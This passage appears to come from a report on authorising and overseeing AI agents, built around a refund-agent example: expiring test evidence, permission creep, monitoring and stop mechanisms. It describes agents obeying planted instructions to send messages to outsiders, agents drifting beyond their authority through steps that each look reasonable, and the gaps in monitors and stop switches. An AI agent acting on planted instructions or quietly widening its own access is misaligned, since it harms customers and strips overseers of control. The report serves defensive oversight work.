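Test results can become out of date even if the tests were sound. Srivastava proposes a register that records, for each result, the exact versions tested, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. An authorisation can't outlast any result it depends on. The refund pilot ends on day 30, or earlier if an over-limit refund completes, a drill fails, or anyone changes the version of the model, the tools or the authorisation service.

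Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. In its example, a company has tested a trading agent in normal markets. If prices suddenly become very volatile, the test results are still valid but no longer apply to the conditions the agent faces. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, adds that new users, new tasks and newly discovered hazards can make a claim lapse without an obvious failure.

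When something in the system changes, Srivastava doesn't discard every result. The effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the result relies on the part that changed:

| How much the result relies on that part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Barely | No effect | No effect | Review |

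*Review* means a person confirms the result still holds. *Retest* means the result can support the current authorisation until a set deadline, but can't justify more access. *Invalid* means the result supports nothing, so the claim becomes unresolved and someone must reconsider the authorisation. If nobody recorded what a result depends on, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

These defaults are illustrative, and the outcome depends on the dependencies a team records. For the refund agent, one sensible choice would be to say that the planted-note tests rely critically on the model, prompt and tools, and somewhat on permissions. The forced-refund tests rely critically on permissions, somewhat on tools, and barely on the model or prompt. The rules then give:

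| Change | Planted-note tests | Forced-refund tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: correct a typo (patch) | Review | No effect |
| Prompt: add a paragraph (minor) | Retest | No effect |
| Model: move to a new generation (major) | Invalid | Review |
| Tool: let the agent send e-mail (major) | Invalid | Retest |
| Permission: raise the limit from $100 to $150 (minor) | Review | Retest |
| Permission: open the main account (major) | Retest | Invalid |

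The e-mail tool needs a new forced-refund test because it may give the agent another way to get money paid out, such as by e-mailing the finance team to ask for payment. In Srivastava's own version, a major model update invalidates the forced-refund result. That seems too strict, since the claim is that the server refuses the refund regardless of what the model outputs.

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. They consider this wasteful because small changes rarely reduce reliability greatly, though some do. Their method lets old evidence count if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Adding an independent safety monitor is a fairly strong reason, but a new model's higher benchmark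 score is a weak one because the model can be better on average and still be worse at resisting planted notes.

### The unsolved problem of many small changes

Srivastava's rules apply to each change separately, so 20 harmless-looking edits could add up to a different agent without triggering a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests that organisations limit accumulated changes, but doesn't say what the limit should be.

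Testing each edit only against the previous version can miss a gradual rise in failures. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of planted notes and each edit adds 0.1 percentage points to that rate. A team would need about 163,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting one such increase at the usual 5% significance level. After 20 edits the rate is 3%, and detecting the difference between the latest version and the original takes only about 770 runs of each. Teams should therefore compare new versions with the last one they tested fully.

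In spring 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code had got worse, and eventually traced them to three small changes. One altered how much reasoning the model did by default, another contained a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and the third added a prompt instruction to write less. Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like random variation, and Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce it at first. According to InfoQ (2026), the prompt instruction had passed weeks of internal tests, but broader tests later found that it reduced quality by 3%. These faults affected quality, not safety, but an agent could also become more likely to follow planted notes, and that change could go unnoticed in the same way.

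*Accountable partial understanding* warns that agents may change too fast for people to maintain the evidence by hand. One answer is to automate the tests. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a system that runs a fixed set of tests after every change to the prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release if an adversarial test produces a single unauthorised tool call. This catches sudden failures well, but a short fixed test set could miss gradual ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing versions and linking dated results to earlier ones, which would at least make a slow decline visible.

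### Widening access by time, record or fresh tests

Three months without trouble is almost no evidence that an agent is reliable if it handled only ten refunds in that time, and much stronger evidence if it handled 10,000. Widening access after a fixed period is the simplest policy, but it doesn't account for this difference.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, measure experience by the amount of operation. They start with an assessor's confidence, before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. They then calculate how much further operation is supported by a record without mishaps. If the initial confidence was 92% and the system has operated without a mishap so far, it has a 95% chance of completing a further five times that amount of operation without one.

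If that applied to the refund pilot, 1,500 clean tickets would support another 7,500. How long those last depends on how quickly the company expands:

| Share of tickets after the pilot | Time until 7,500 more tickets |
|---|---|
| 5% | 150 days |
| 10% | 75 days |
| 100% | 7.5 days |

Widening access in stages lets the company collect more evidence before it goes beyond what its existing evidence supports. But 92% is a high initial confidence to claim. With 50%, the clean pilot would support only 300 more tickets, about seven hours at full volume. A short, well-checked server program might justify high initial confidence, but a language model's judgement doesn't. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap invalidates the argument.

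A clean record is therefore a reasonable basis for giving an agent more of the same work, but a poor one for giving it a new kind of access, because a thousand correct refunds don't test how it handles open transfers. The record also has to be long enough. Taneja and Weber criticise the default of ten clean approvals, but their own product still ships with it.

AWS's design widens an agent's access based on a score from its last 50 actions. The agent starts with permission to read and list, then gains write access, and can eventually get full access, with its actions checked only afterwards. Even after 50 actions without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%. The access tiers also aren't based on the consequences of failure, so an agent on probation may be able to read customer records. AWS gives no data on how well the scheme works.

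Of these methods, only fresh tests can examine access the agent has never had, though testers may miss a route and a model may recognise the test. A good policy would use the calendar to decide when to review an agent, and the agent's record to decide how much more of the same work to give it. It would use fresh tests before granting any new kind of access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but would adjust permissions to the risk in areas such as healthcare. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent can't promote itself, and each promotion requires both evidence and a recorded human decision.

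### How access grows without a decision

Agents gain much of their access without going through a promotion. Users of Claude Code, for example, can write rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and Anthropic reports that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A user who allows Python in order to run one script may not realise how much else the agent can then do.

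Agents also keep permissions after the tasks that required them are finished. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this leftover access in 12 invented workflows. Suppose an agent must read a file, change a setting and then send a message. A company can grant all three permissions at the start, or grant each one when the agent needs it. With either method, if nobody removes the permissions, the agent can still read files and change settings while it sends the message. Across the workflows, the two methods produced the same amount of leftover access. Removing each permission after its last use left none.

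The researchers also ran an e-mail task with Qwen2 7B, an old and weak model. They planted an instruction for the agent to send a second message to an outsider. The agent did so in all nine runs where its permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The trial was tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which permission each step needed, which a real company would have to work out.

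*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that exceed their authority through a series of steps that each look reasonable. It groups these excesses by data, tools, scope and time. The refund agent could start reading order histories that a ticket doesn't require, use an e-mail tool outside its approved set, change a record in a delivery firm's system, and schedule a follow-up for after the ticket closes. A reviewer who checked each step separately might approve them all.

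*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that a permission can last long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

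A company can catch much of this growth by regularly listing what the agent's credentials allow and comparing that with the approved list. It should remove any extra access unless someone authorises it based on evidence. PocketOS's token would have stood out in such a comparison.

### Detecting failures before they do harm

Monitoring protects people only if somebody can act on it in time. Srivastava breaks this into three probabilities:

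share of harmful failures stopped = P(detected) × P(acted on in time, given detection) × P(contained, given timely action)

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the result is 57.6%, so 42.4% of the harm remains even though the monitor detects nine failures in ten. This assumes that missed failures are no more harmful than detected ones. For a deletion that takes nine seconds, the second probability is close to zero for any human reviewer, so the product is also close to zero.

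The refund agent's monitoring includes a daily report of attempted and completed refunds. This is soon enough to correct wrong refunds if the company can recall a payment for, say, three days, but too late to prevent a disclosure, which is complete as soon as the customer reads the reply. For that risk, the company has to monitor attempts that the server blocked, which can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. A rise in blocked requests for other customers' records may mean that an attacker is probing the agent or that a model update has changed its behaviour.

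Taken literally, Srivastava's rules can require less frequent checks of the signals when detection may be slow. Disclosure in the refund example is a moderate but irreversible harm. With tested controls, current evidence and fast detection, the rules require daily checks. If detection may be slow, they require only weekly checks, because a less demanding rule then applies to moderate harms. This is presumably an oversight. Treating any irreversible harm of this kind as class 3 corrects it, and slow detection then requires daily checks, a weekly human review and a monthly retest of the controls.

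Monitors can also fail, so somebody has to test them. AWS's design adds artificial cases to a small share of live traffic and checks whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order. The company should also break the monitor on purpose and check whether anyone notices.

### Reducing access and stopping the agent

The company should decide before launch what will make it reduce the agent's access, because a team in the middle of an incident will be tempted to wait for more information. Srivastava's defaults, with examples for the refund agent, are:

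| Trigger | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A severe or irreversible harm occurs | Stop until someone has reviewed it | A customer sees another customer's account |
| A control against such a harm fails a retest | Escalate, or stop if it was the only barrier | A forced query returns the wrong customer's record |
| A signal crosses its limit without harm | Escalate, and restrict if the limit concerns how much the agent handles | Blocked refund requests jump from two a day to 40 |
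| Evidence about such a harm expires | End full deployment; restrict only if a tested control still prevents the harm | The result for the customer-record check passes its expiry date |
| Near misses repeat | Remediate | The same planted note keeps triggering refund requests |
| Reviewers can't keep up | Escalate | A person who can check 50 alerts a day receives 300 |

The company can restrict the agent without stopping it completely. It can lower the refund limit, have the agent only draft refunds for staff to issue, or remove its access to records. The response should fit the harm, since a lower refund limit won't stop a leak.

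Anyone who supervises the agent, including support staff and the engineer on call, should be able to stop it without asking permission. Restarting it should require the person who authorised it and new evidence that the problem is fixed. A mistaken stop means an afternoon of answering tickets by hand, while a mistaken delay could expose more customers. *The Digital Apprentice* describes a system that likewise withdraws autonomy automatically when quality drops but needs a person to restore it. Stopping some agents abruptly is dangerous, however. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some patients in neither system, so its owner needs a tested way to finish or reverse the move.

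The off switch must work outside the agent. AWS uses a single rule that denies every tool call at the gateway between the agent and its tools, typically within seconds. But actions that have already passed the gateway may still be waiting to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trade that has been approved and queued when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. If the program that processes the queue treats the trade as already approved, it will carry it out under the old limit. The proposed fix is to number each version of the agent's authority, stamp every approved action with the current number, and reject any action whose number is out of date when it is about to take effect. To test this on the refund agent, a stop drill should begin with a refund already in the queue.
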